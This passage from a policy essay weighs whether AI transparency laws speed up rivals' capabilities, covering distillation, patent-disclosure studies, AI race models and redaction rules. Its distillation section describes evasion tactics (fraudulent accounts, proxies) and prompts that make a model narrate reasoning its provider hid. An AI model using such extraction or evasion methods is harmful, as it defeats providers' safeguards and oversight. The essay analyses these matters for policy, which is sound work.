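| Delay before publication | Gain if r is 9 months | Average gain if r is 3 or 15 months |
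|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 6 months | 0 | 3 months |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 |

When *r* is uncertain, the six-month delay removes only half of the average gain. A short delay works well for information that rivals were about to discover themselves, but disclosing it would have helped them little anyway. It works badly for the rare secret that would otherwise have stayed secret for a long time, so a regulator who bases the delay on the typical case will leave the most important information poorly protected.

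The gain also measures how much earlier a follower gets one method, which is different from months of overall progress. If the method is the training trick from the earlier example, worth about 35 days of progress, a follower that gets it six months early will have models about 35 days ahead of schedule during those six months. Unless it uses those better models to build something lasting, it then loses the advantage, because it would have had the trick by then anyway.

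The model leaves out a good deal:

- A hint can shorten a search without ending it, whereas the model treats a method as either published or secret.
- Several followers may read the same document, each with its own *r* and *a*.
- A company that has to publish may do less research or write vaguer documents.
- A company may race harder after learning how close its rival is, even if it learns no method.
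- The follower may gain without the frontier moving at all.

### Distillation and the September advisory

A competitor can also learn from a model by using it. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies put the total at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

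According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies alleged that the companies avoided detection by using fraudulent accounts, resellers that strip out identifying data, and a gray market of proxies that hide where a request comes from. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, which can recover reasoning that the provider meant to hide. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

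Distillation doesn't always take billions of tokens. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a 72-billion-weight model from Alibaba. Reuters found this project and many others in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

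People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason". China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusations. In May the state-run Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026) had credited the country's own innovation, citing a prize-winning paper on how models handle long texts.

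American companies disagree too. Anthropic and OpenAI pressed for the investigation. In February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of running more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But in July Nvidia's chief executive published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorized data collection, and Meta, Microsoft and others also signed it. The White House makes a similar distinction. The president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, condemned covert campaigns but said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

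Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial or national interest in the answer. It seems most plausible that distillation is one important factor among several. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced chips. Chinese companies have also published useful methods of their own.

Even on that milder view, distillation weakens the case against transparency laws. A safety framework adds very little to what competitors can learn from a few million of a model's answers. If Congress wanted to slow the spread of capabilities, it would do better to start by cracking down on the fraudulent accounts used for distillation than by limiting transparency reports.

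However, this reasoning applies only to models that rivals can query, because they cannot distill a model that a company keeps internal. Distillation also trains a student model to behave like its teacher without revealing how the developer trained the teacher. If companies keep more of their strongest models internal, rivals will learn less from products, and disclosures about those models will make up a larger share of what rivals learn.

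### Whether rivals can use it

A leading AI company's competitors employ people who could have invented most of its methods, so they should be able to understand a good description of one. Competitors with the fewest chips may have the most to gain. A company that can't buy more computing power will value a method that saves 20% of it more than a company that can. US export controls have put several Chinese developers in that position, and in November the US government said it would tighten the controls again.

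A rival can understand a method and still not get it to work. Its engineers may have to adapt the method to different chips, data and software, and a technique that helps a very large training run may do nothing for a small one. A brief description also helps a rival less than a full one. A rival that reads "We changed the order of the training data" learns where to look, but could spend months trying orders that don't help.

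An American patent must describe an invention in "full, clear, concise and exact terms" so that a skilled person can make and use it. None of the AI laws requires anything close to this much detail. A regulator could use the patent standard to decide what should not be published, treating a passage as too detailed if a skilled engineer at a rival could reproduce the method from it.

### Catching up and moving ahead

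Suppose a developer eight months behind the leader learns something that saves it two months. It is now six months behind, but the most capable model in the world is no more capable than before. If disclosure under the current laws helped anyone, most of it would probably work this way, because the leaders publish the most and the developers behind them have the most to learn. The same pattern appears in patents. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a research brief covering about 1.5 million American and Chinese patents, finds that China still learns more from America than America does from China, even though China files more patents.

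The argument that disclosure moves the frontier is strongest when companies are nearly level, since each probably knows something that the others don't. Imagine two equal companies that each know ten training tricks, six of them in common. If both publish everything, each learns four new tricks. If each trick cuts the computation needed for training by 20% and the tricks combine perfectly, both companies can do about 2.4 times as much training with the same chips. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that puts them about 141 days ahead of where they would have been without sharing. These numbers are invented, and tricks seldom combine perfectly, but pooling them does let both companies advance the frontier beyond what either was about to reach alone.

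It is hard to say how close the real companies are. In April, a news report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2026) cited a finding by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that the gap between the best US and Chinese models had "effectively closed." But in September the US agencies wrote as if Chinese companies were still closing it. The leading American companies are certainly close enough to one another for pooling to matter.

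Leaders also use what followers produce. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. A method that helps a follower could therefore return to the leader in improved form, though building a product on an open model is much easier than using it to train a better frontier model.

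Helping followers catch up can do harm even if the frontier doesn't move, because it spreads dangerous capabilities more widely, including to developers with weaker safeguards. The US agencies worried that distillation improves China's military and cyberattack capabilities, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. This is a serious reason to keep methods out of public documents, but it concerns who has a capability and would hold even if overall progress were slow.

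### Evidence from patents, wartime secrecy and company accounts

Nobody has yet measured whether an AI transparency law speeds up capabilities. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and researchers have no comparable group of developers that it doesn't cover. But economists have studied forced disclosure and forced secrecy in other fields.

The closest comparable case for method information is a change in American patent law. Before 2000, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish most applications after 18 months. Twenty-six Nobel laureates opposed the change, warning that it would harm inventors and lead to fewer new inventions.

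Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, tested this with 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003. Each had a European "twin," an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office, which had published after 18 months all along. If a technology became more popular for some other reason, citations to both twins should have risen. They found instead that the American patents pulled ahead:

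- Later patents cited them 14.7% more often over ten years.
- The average wait for their first few citations fell by 25–29%.
- Highly similar patents overlapped less, which suggests that inventors did less duplicate work.
- Companies whose patents the law brought into the open about 16 months sooner than average raised their research spending by 4%.

They first estimated that disclosure came about two years earlier on average. The published version, *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023), lowered the estimate to about a year and a half.

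This is good evidence that publishing methods helps other people build on them. The effects were largest in industries where more applicants had chosen secrecy when the law allowed it, and AI companies value secrecy highly. AI laboratories probably duplicate much of one another's work, so requiring them to publish their methods could speed up the field without extra spending.

The finding applies poorly to existing AI transparency laws. Patents contain the full method and AI transparency reports mostly don't, so the study is closer to a test of publishing research than of publishing a safety framework. The 1999 law also let inventors, once their patents were granted, claim royalties from anyone who had used the published invention in the meantime. An AI developer that discloses an unpatented technique can't do this. Citations also don't measure months of progress. Finally, the law published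 applications after eighteen months, which is quick for a patent office, but most AI training recipes would be obsolete by then.

The US government did the reverse in the Second World War, ordering inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25, in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Anyone who disclosed an invention against orders risked up to two years in prison. The government lifted nearly all the orders together in November 1945, so applications from early in the war stayed secret for years and those from 1945 for only a few months.

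Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate how secrecy affected later invention. Among companies outside the government's research program, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret application from 1945 than one from 1940, after adjusting for how other patents of the same age and type fared. Most of the missing inventions were a "lost generation" from the first few years, after which the difference faded. The orders also kept the technology hidden. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only after the orders ended.

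This supports the premise that rivals don't always find things out for themselves. But wartime secrecy was easier to maintain than an AI company's, because inventors faced prison for disclosure and mostly couldn't sell the invention, whereas AI developers sell access to their models and lose staff to competitors. The orders also delayed patent rights and commercial use, so lost profits may partly explain the missing inventions. Gross found that affected companies, especially small ones, shifted away from the fields in which they had received secrecy orders, and the shift lasted until at least 1960.

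Gross found no detectable loss of later citations for companies with government research contracts, which is encouraging for limited sharing. The reason may be that these companies could ask permission to show secret inventions to approved firms, but they also differed from the other companies in many ways.

Company accounts are more like risk information, because they contain no technical methods. European law requires limited-liability companies above a certain size to publish full financial statements, while smaller ones can publish much less. Countries set the size limit differently, so the same industry may have many companies publishing full statements in one country and few in another. In *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019) compared industries in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018, using confidential surveys of what companies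 had introduced or improved.

They found that requiring another 10% of companies in an industry to report was associated with a 5% fall in the share of companies that innovated. Total spending on innovation did not fall, because larger companies spent more as smaller ones cut back. Big companies seem to have learned from the accounts which small markets were profitable. After Germany began properly enforcing its reporting rules in 2007, total spending on innovation did fall at the local level, mostly in niche markets with one or two companies.

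A disclosure can therefore help competitors without explaining any technique. But this probably matters little among the leading AI companies, since everyone already knows that powerful models are valuable. The state laws also place their main duties on large companies, which exposes them to small ones, while the European accounting rules exposed small companies to large ones. Breuer and colleagues are cautious about the shift toward larger companies, which may only reflect that the largest had to report under every country's rules.

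Disclosure could also slow the frontier if it made leading companies less willing to invest, a possibility that the argument about acceleration tends to miss. The accounting study, *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?* (Valentine, 2019), examines the 1999 patent law and describes how a company loses some of its lead by disclosing but gains knowledge from its rivals' disclosures. An AI company that had to publish every training recipe might well cut its research, but it is hard to imagine one doing so because it had to publish a safety framework.

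### Whether faster progress is worse

The main reason to want slower progress is that safety work takes time, and more money can't speed up some of it. Researchers need to learn how to tell whether a model's reasoning is honest. Legislatures need years to pass laws, and regulators need more time to hire people who can apply them. If capabilities arrive a year sooner but safety work doesn't keep up, people will have to manage more powerful models with methods that aren't ready. The oversight gap that Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe would then grow when the danger is greatest.

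Many people think faster progress, or at least wider diffusion, would be good. Bommasani and colleagues expect advances in medicine, agriculture, clean technology and education, and slower progress would delay them. Competition also lowers prices. When several companies know how to build a good model, a hospital in Nairobi is less likely to have to pay whatever one firm charges.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has built fully open models at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks* that openness spreads knowledge, lets academics without large computers help study frontier models, and reduces the risk that a few companies become too powerful. Most of the downsides of transparency that Lambert has seen concern competition between companies. The public may not be harmed when a laboratory loses its lead, and could benefit if the alternative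 is one company that nobody can challenge.

Much of the disagreement depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is, which patent data can't settle. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that having more advanced AI a month sooner would save 100,000 lives through better medicine. With about 8 billion people alive, an added extinction risk of one in 80,000 would cancel that benefit, even ignoring future generations. The premise will seem obvious to someone who thinks speeding up by a month adds a risk of one in 1,000, but someone who thinks it adds none will see only the lives lost to delay. Lambert might take the second view, since he considers a sudden takeoff in machine intelligence unlikely.

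The benefits of diffusion are also easier to defend than the benefits of speed. A hospital gains from cheap access to an existing model, and competition can provide that even while the leading companies take longer to build the next one. The case for spreading knowledge is strongest for well-understood models and for information about risks, which outsiders need to check the companies' work. It is weakest for a new training method that only the leading companies can afford to use, because publishing it would speed up the frontier without helping the hospital for some time.

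Lambert seems to accept part of this distinction. He generally favors complete openness, but he would let only prescreened people see new "algorithmic tricks" that substantially change how a model works if publishing them would seriously harm a company's competitive position.

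## How knowing a rival's progress changes a race

Letting only prescreened people see new algorithms, as Lambert suggests, would not stop competitors from learning how far ahead or behind they are. Even without learning how a rival's model works, a developer that finds out it is a month behind may cut its safety testing short to catch up, while one that finds out it is two years ahead can test for longer. The danger is that companies take less care, which could happen even if no model arrived any sooner.

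*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities, listed this among the hazards of sharing test results. Nobody has measured how often it happens. The arguments rest mostly on game theory, which can show what the effect depends on but not how large it is in the AI industry.

### A race with and without information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, *x*, is a random number between 0 and *µ*. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

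A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI. The number *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, because a team can gain at most one point by dropping every precaution.

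Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2:

- If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose complete safety. A small cut would add as much disaster risk as it gained in chances of winning.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x*/2. Strong teams take more care because they expect to win anyway.
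- If both know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The trailing team would drop every precaution to win, so the leader can afford only as much care as its lead allows.

Suppose the two teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. If each team knows both capabilities, the leader chooses 0.2 and the risk is 80%. But if the trailing team's capability were only 0.4, the leader would choose complete safety if both capabilities were known, while the risk would still be 25% if each team knew only its own.

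Over all possible pairs, the formulas give an average risk of 33% with private knowledge and 42% with public knowledge. Making capabilities public doubles the average risk, from 33% to 67%, when the trailing team has more than half the leader's capability, and halves it, to 17%, when the trailing team has less than half. The two cases are equally likely.

The formulas give these risks for other settings:

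| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues summarized their result by saying that more information increases the danger. In the body of the paper, they acknowledged the exception in the third row, where enmity and *µ* are both low and public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Complete ignorance is always safest, but legislators can hardly use that finding because AI companies test their own models and know roughly how good they are. A disclosure law could only move companies from private knowledge toward public knowledge.

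### Adding luck

In that model the team with the highest score wins for certain, so a tiny lead is worth almost any risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a chance of winning. They described two states racing for a dangerous military technology, but the structure is otherwise the same. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the chance that state 1 wins is

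e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 0 the winner is random. As *m* grows, the state with the higher score becomes more and more certain to win, until the model matches the earlier one.

Decisiveness determines how much a state gains by reducing safety. Suppose two states are tied and one lowers its safety level by 0.1. At *m* = 2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55%, which is hardly worth the extra risk of disaster. At *m* = 20, it rises to 88%. If luck plays no part, it rises to 100%.

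If both states know they are tied, the equations imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/(*em*), up to 1, where *e* is again enmity. With enmity at 0.9, they take every precaution at *m* = 2, but the risk of disaster is about 63% at *m* = 6 and 89% at *m* = 20. In the earlier model, tied rivals take no precautions and disaster is certain.

This explains why the two papers reach different conclusions. Public knowledge is dangerous mainly when rivals are close, and close rivals become much more careful as luck starts to matter. Under private knowledge, most of the danger comes from weak states that cut corners because they don't know how strong the other side is, and luck changes their behavior more slowly. So as decisiveness falls, public knowledge goes from being more dangerous than private knowledge to being safer. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, the switch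 happens at about *m* = 6.

Nobody knows what *m* is for AI, so a legislator can't use that figure to decide what developers must publish. The direction of the result is more useful. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high near the end. On that view, a disclosure that is safe today could become dangerous later.

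They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety matters too, both sides take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This case seems closer to AI, where a company in third place can also lose control of a model.

Historical examples show that information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Reliable information might have prevented some of that buildup. But when the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Americans that they were behind in a close race, President Eisenhower sped up a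 satellite program that he had allowed to drift.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are weak evidence for it. Both also mainly concern speed and spending, and offer little evidence on whether anyone skipped precautions. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cite AI companies, which regularly published capability results and still invested heavily in safety. But a company may invest in safety to please customers, staff or regulators, whatever it knows about its rivals. The three researchers sensibly warn readers not to rely too much on any one model, including theirs.

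### Bostrom's distinction between kinds of openness

Sharing a method can shrink the gap between rivals, while disclosing a capability only shows them how large the gap is. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers several kinds of openness separately, including openness about science and code, capabilities, safety techniques, and goals and governance.

Bostrom worried most about the sharing of science and code. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leader's advantage shrinks and it may be unable to pause. Suppose the controls for a very advanced AI take six months to build after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a three-month lead must either skip some of that work or let a less careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if a safe system runs much slower than an unsafe one. Bostrom considered the leader's reduced ability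 to pause more important than any general speedup of AI. Arguments about transparency laws don't usually give it that priority.

Bostrom expected openness about capabilities to have "a mixed effect." It helps society prepare, and better forecasts of danger could bring more money into safety work when it is most needed. Governments would also see more clearly when to intervene and might take over the leading projects, though he was unsure whether that would be good. He cited the 2013 model for the risk that openness could worsen the race, but called the model simple.

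Bostrom favored openness about safety techniques, and generally about goals and governance too, because rivals who trust one another have less reason to cut corners. A developer that expects to share in a rival's success also has less reason to race. (Some people make a stronger claim for publishing every algorithm, which they think would remove the incentive altogether.)

### When rivals can respond to one another

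In both race models, the competitors choose their safety levels once. Real companies can watch each other and react, so a company may be willing to slow down if it can see that its rival has slowed down too.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop advancing a technology that could destroy them both. If each firm would quickly notice that its rival had stopped, both eventually stop. If it would take too long to notice, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. But when each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, noticing sooner can tempt both to wait for the other to stop first. If they would notice even sooner, stopping becomes worthwhile again.

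A later model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms speed up, slow down and pause while safety research advances at a fixed rate. They found that hidden internal AI models make mutual restraint harder. If a company can keep a model secret for six months, it can break an agreement and build a six-month lead before anyone responds. This is a strong argument for disclosing internal capabilities, at least if companies are seriously trying to slow down together. If they aren't, they may only use the same disclosure to decide how hard to race.

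### Warnings that reveal progress

Rivals can learn who is ahead even from a report that contains only risk information. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) modeled a company that finds proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn the public. Advanced projects produce such findings more often, so a competitor can infer progress from the warning and may speed up in response.

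In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the companies with a dangerous finding are at an advanced stage. The competitor speeds up if it thinks a company is more than 60% likely to be advanced. But advanced companies have more to lose if the competitor speeds up, so they keep quiet more often, which makes a voluntary warning weaker evidence of progress than the finding itself. The competitor speeds up after about 61% of warnings.

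A law that made every company publish every such finding would remove this selection, and the competitor would then accelerate every time. In the example, a public warning lets defenders cut the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points, but a competitor's acceleration adds 4, so mandatory publication would raise the risk by 1 point. A confidential report that cut the risk by only 2 points would be better, because the competitor would never hear of it. Ding invented these numbers for illustration, and with different ones publication could easily be the better option. Still, legislators can't assume that compulsory warnings will have the same effects as voluntary ones.

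Ding also cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the motion of fluids, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that a leading company can react quickly to news of progress. But OpenAI was reacting to a rumor, which a disclosure law can't prevent, and redirecting research is different from skipping safety tests.

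### How well the models fit AI companies

The AI industry has several leading companies. The table shows that in the 2013 model, going from two teams to five raises the risk far more than making capabilities public does. It also narrows the average gap between the top two teams from a third of *µ* to a sixth. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. If competition already leaves companies with little room for caution, hiding their test scores from one another won't give them much more.

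Companies also release AI models often, and rivals can test them, so mandatory reports on them can't change the race much. The models of races matter more for systems that a company keeps internal. Rivals learn about those systems through rumors and hiring, and may overestimate each other as the Air Force did in 1957. Accurate disclosure could calm or alarm them, depending on what they had believed.

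A single release seldom decides the race, since a company that falls behind in March may lead again by June and earn billions in the meantime. This suggests that decisiveness is low and that there is less enmity than between wartime enemies. That could change if companies come to believe that automating AI research will make a small lead permanent. Their race would then be much more like the one Armstrong and colleagues described, and learning that a rival was two months ahead could be dangerous.

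The race models also use a known, fixed trade-off in which each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Real developers often don't know how safe their models are or how much delay a precaution will cause. Some precautions cause almost no delay, and others, like human feedback training, make the product better. Knowing a rival's position gives a company no reason to drop those, but it puts pressure on measures that take time, such as a month of testing before internal use. Disclosure can also reveal that a type of AI model is more dangerous than companies thought, which should make them all more careful. The two race models leave out this effect because each team in them already knows exactly what risk it is taking.

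These models also leave out governments. In the example with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, public knowledge pushed the leader's safety level down to 0.2. Suppose a regulator required a minimum of 0.5. The trailing team could then score at most 0.8, so the leader could choose 0.7 and still stay ahead, and the risk would fall from 80% to 30%. A rule that slows both teams equally lets the leader be more cautious without falling behind. The regulator would need to check the safety levels, which is a reason to require disclosure to the government even where publishing would make the race worse.

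### Which disclosures reveal a rival's position

Benchmark scores for an unreleased model give competitors the most direct indication of where they stand. If the scores reveal a close race, they may cause some harm even though competitors learn no methods from them.

How a company divides its computing power is a sign of what it will do next, so a sharp shift toward internal models could alarm rivals, as Charnock and colleagues warn. This information could also help show that a company had slowed down, which would be valuable if several companies agreed to slow down.

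The pace of automation is probably the most sensitive of the three. If a company reports that AI has doubled the speed of its research, rivals learn that it may be pulling ahead and that the race may soon become more decisive. Governments need to know this for the same reason. Anthropic's November announcement of accelerated progress informed rivals and governments at the same time.

The race models give little reason to withhold safety frameworks, tests of safeguards, the share of code changes that experts review, or the rules for delaying a release. These describe how careful a company is and mostly don't reveal who is ahead. Publishing them might also reduce enmity if they show rivals that a company takes safety seriously. In the two-team example with *µ* = 2, halving enmity cuts the risk under public knowledge from 42% to 23%, while making capabilities private again cuts it only to 33%.

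## Who receives the information, and what may be withheld

A government may need to know how quickly a company is automating its research, but a rival that learned this might cut its own safety testing short. Legislators can address this conflict by requiring the company to give a regulator the exact figure and publish a vaguer description. This helps only if the regulator can act on the information and keep it secret.

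| Recipient | What the recipient can do with the information | How rivals might get it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Compare companies, hold them to their promises, press for new laws | They read it the same day |
| A regulator | Order changes, impose fines, compare confidential reports from several companies | Hacking, records requests, officials who take jobs in the industry |
| An auditor | Check a company's claims against its own records | Staff who move to a rival or work for several clients |
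| Vetted researchers | Find mistakes in a company's tests and design better ones | Publications, careless storage, later jobs at AI companies |
| Rival developers | Fix the same flaw, or copy the method | They already have it |

Publishing information opens it to the most critics, and the company can't choose them. Fewer people read a confidential report to a regulator, but they have more power to act on it. If three companies confidentially report the same kind of near miss, the regulator may be the only one who can see the pattern.

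An auditor usually sees the most detail. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows more to outside evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. Readers have to trust the evaluators about whatever stays secret.

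Vetted researchers could supply expertise that a regulator can't afford to hire. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest social media platforms. A platform that fears for its trade secrets can ask the regulator to change the request, but it must suggest another way to provide the data. A similar scheme would be difficult in AI because many academic researchers go on to work for AI companies, and a student who has read one company's training recipe would still know it if she joined a rival.

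The risk of a leak depends on how many people have access as well as on their discretion. Suppose each person with access has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year. With ten people, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10%, and with 100 it is about 63%.

Hackers can break into a system even when few people have access to it. In 2016, hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and stole companies' unpublished earnings reports, which traders used to make more than $4 million. An agency that held research data from every leading AI company would attract more capable thieves, so it should probably collect only the data it has the staff to use.

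### Ways to limit what rivals learn

Tiered disclosure gives each recipient a different level of detail. In the earlier example, Larkspur's regulator would get the unreleased model's exact score, while the public would get only a summary.

Charnock and colleagues favor this approach for internal models. If even a summary of a company's computing resources might intensify a race, they would have the company share it only with regulators or with outsiders who sign nondisclosure agreements. They also argue that confidentiality can make a company more candid, because it has less to fear from admitting shortcomings. But until the risks of disclosure are clearer, they would let each company decide what to make public. This is a significant weakness, because the company has its own reasons to prefer secrecy.

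Larkspur could publish the exact score after a delay. Delay works better for a score than for a training method, because a score loses most of its value to rivals once they have similar models, while a training method could stay useful for years. Publishing the score later also lets outsiders check whether the original summary was fair.

Aggregation combines figures from several companies, but it may not hide one company's figure if the others publish theirs. Suppose a regulator publishes an average success rate of 45% for four companies, and three of them have already announced rates of 30%, 40% and 50%. Anyone can then work out that the fourth company's rate is 60%, even if that company wanted to keep it private. Anonymous incident reports have a similar problem, because an unusual incident may identify the company.

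Summaries are the simplest of these tools, but the writer decides what to leave out. A regulator can reduce this problem by specifying the questions a summary must answer and checking the published answers against the full record.

Secure viewing lets someone read a document without taking it away. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would let a company require its compliance auditor to work on the company's premises, and would let it restrict the auditor's copying and note-taking. These restrictions make files harder to steal, though the auditor can still remember the contents. They also make some checks harder. An auditor can read a safety policy under these conditions, but may need to rerun calculations with different assumptions to test a claim about the pace of research.

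### The redaction rules

When a company redacts a document, it removes passages it would otherwise have to publish. The laws differ most in whether a government official automatically receives the removed text.

| Law or code | Permitted grounds | Explanation and full text | Public-records requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other law | The developer describes and justifies the redaction, and keeps the text for five years | Exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk and employees' reports |
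| EU Code of Practice | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | The developer needn't justify each removal, but the AI Office gets the fuller document | No blanket exemption, but officials can refuse requests to protect commercial interests or public security |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | California's grounds, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" | The developer describes and justifies the redaction, keeps the text for five years and sends the full version to the Commerce Department | Exempts verifiers' reports and supporting material |

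New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's law on most points, and their redaction rules appear to be much the same. New York also makes the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use confidential.

California's rule has two weaknesses. A company must explain a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction," so it can say very little if it claims that saying more would reveal the secret. The state also doesn't automatically receive the redacted text. An investigator could demand it, but would first need a reason to be suspicious.

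Under the EU Code, the developer gives its full safety framework and Model Report to the AI Office, and publishes summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The regulator sees more than in California, but the public may see less.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department compare the redacted and full versions. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed verifiers, and federal officials or a participating state attorney general could request a review of redactions in the verifiers' reports. The Under Secretary, the bill's new AI official, would have 30 days to decide whether a redaction was proper. The bill creates no similar procedure for safety frameworks or transparency reports. Its rules for the annual compliance audit are also confusing, because one clause gives officials access to a redacted report, while another requires the company to send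 them the full version of anything it redacts.

The bill's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers material from the verification program, but not incident reports or quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. Officials would have to restrict access to these reports and summaries, and could probably withhold them under the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information. A specific exemption would make companies more confident about reporting accidents frankly.

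The bill's protection for "risk-prevention mechanisms" is newer than the earlier federal draft, which allowed redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. It makes sense to withhold details that would help someone get around a monitor. But the protection could also let a company hide that its monitor often fails, even though outsiders can know the failure rate without learning how to cause a failure.

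### Is speeding up a rival a permitted ground?

None of these rules mentions capability acceleration. A company that wants to withhold something because it would help a competitor build stronger models has to call it a trade secret, or argue that publication would endanger public safety or national security.

Trade secrecy will usually be enough to justify withholding information. An unpublished training recipe clearly qualifies as a trade secret, and even a list of published techniques could qualify if nobody outside the company knows which ones it chose. But a regulator who accepts trade secrecy alone as a justification doesn't have to consider whether disclosure would help rivals build anything sooner.

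The safety grounds for withholding information are less certain. A company could argue that disclosure would endanger the public by speeding up less careful rivals, but accepting this argument would let the company withhold almost anything by claiming that its competitors are reckless.

The redaction rules also allow companies to withhold information but do not require it. OpenAI was free to publish its record of pretraining loss even if that helped competitors. If acceleration harms the public, it is strange to leave the decision to publish to a company that may gain from publicity or from setting an industry standard.

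A separate ground for withholding information that would speed up capabilities could be better if it were narrow. Without limits, it would give companies another excuse for secrecy. A company using it would tell the regulator what a rival could do sooner with the information and roughly how much time the rival would save. That explanation would have to stay confidential, because competitors could learn from it which secrets were valuable. Permission to withhold the information could expire after a year unless the company showed that disclosure would still speed up rivals.

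### METR's Frontier Risk Report

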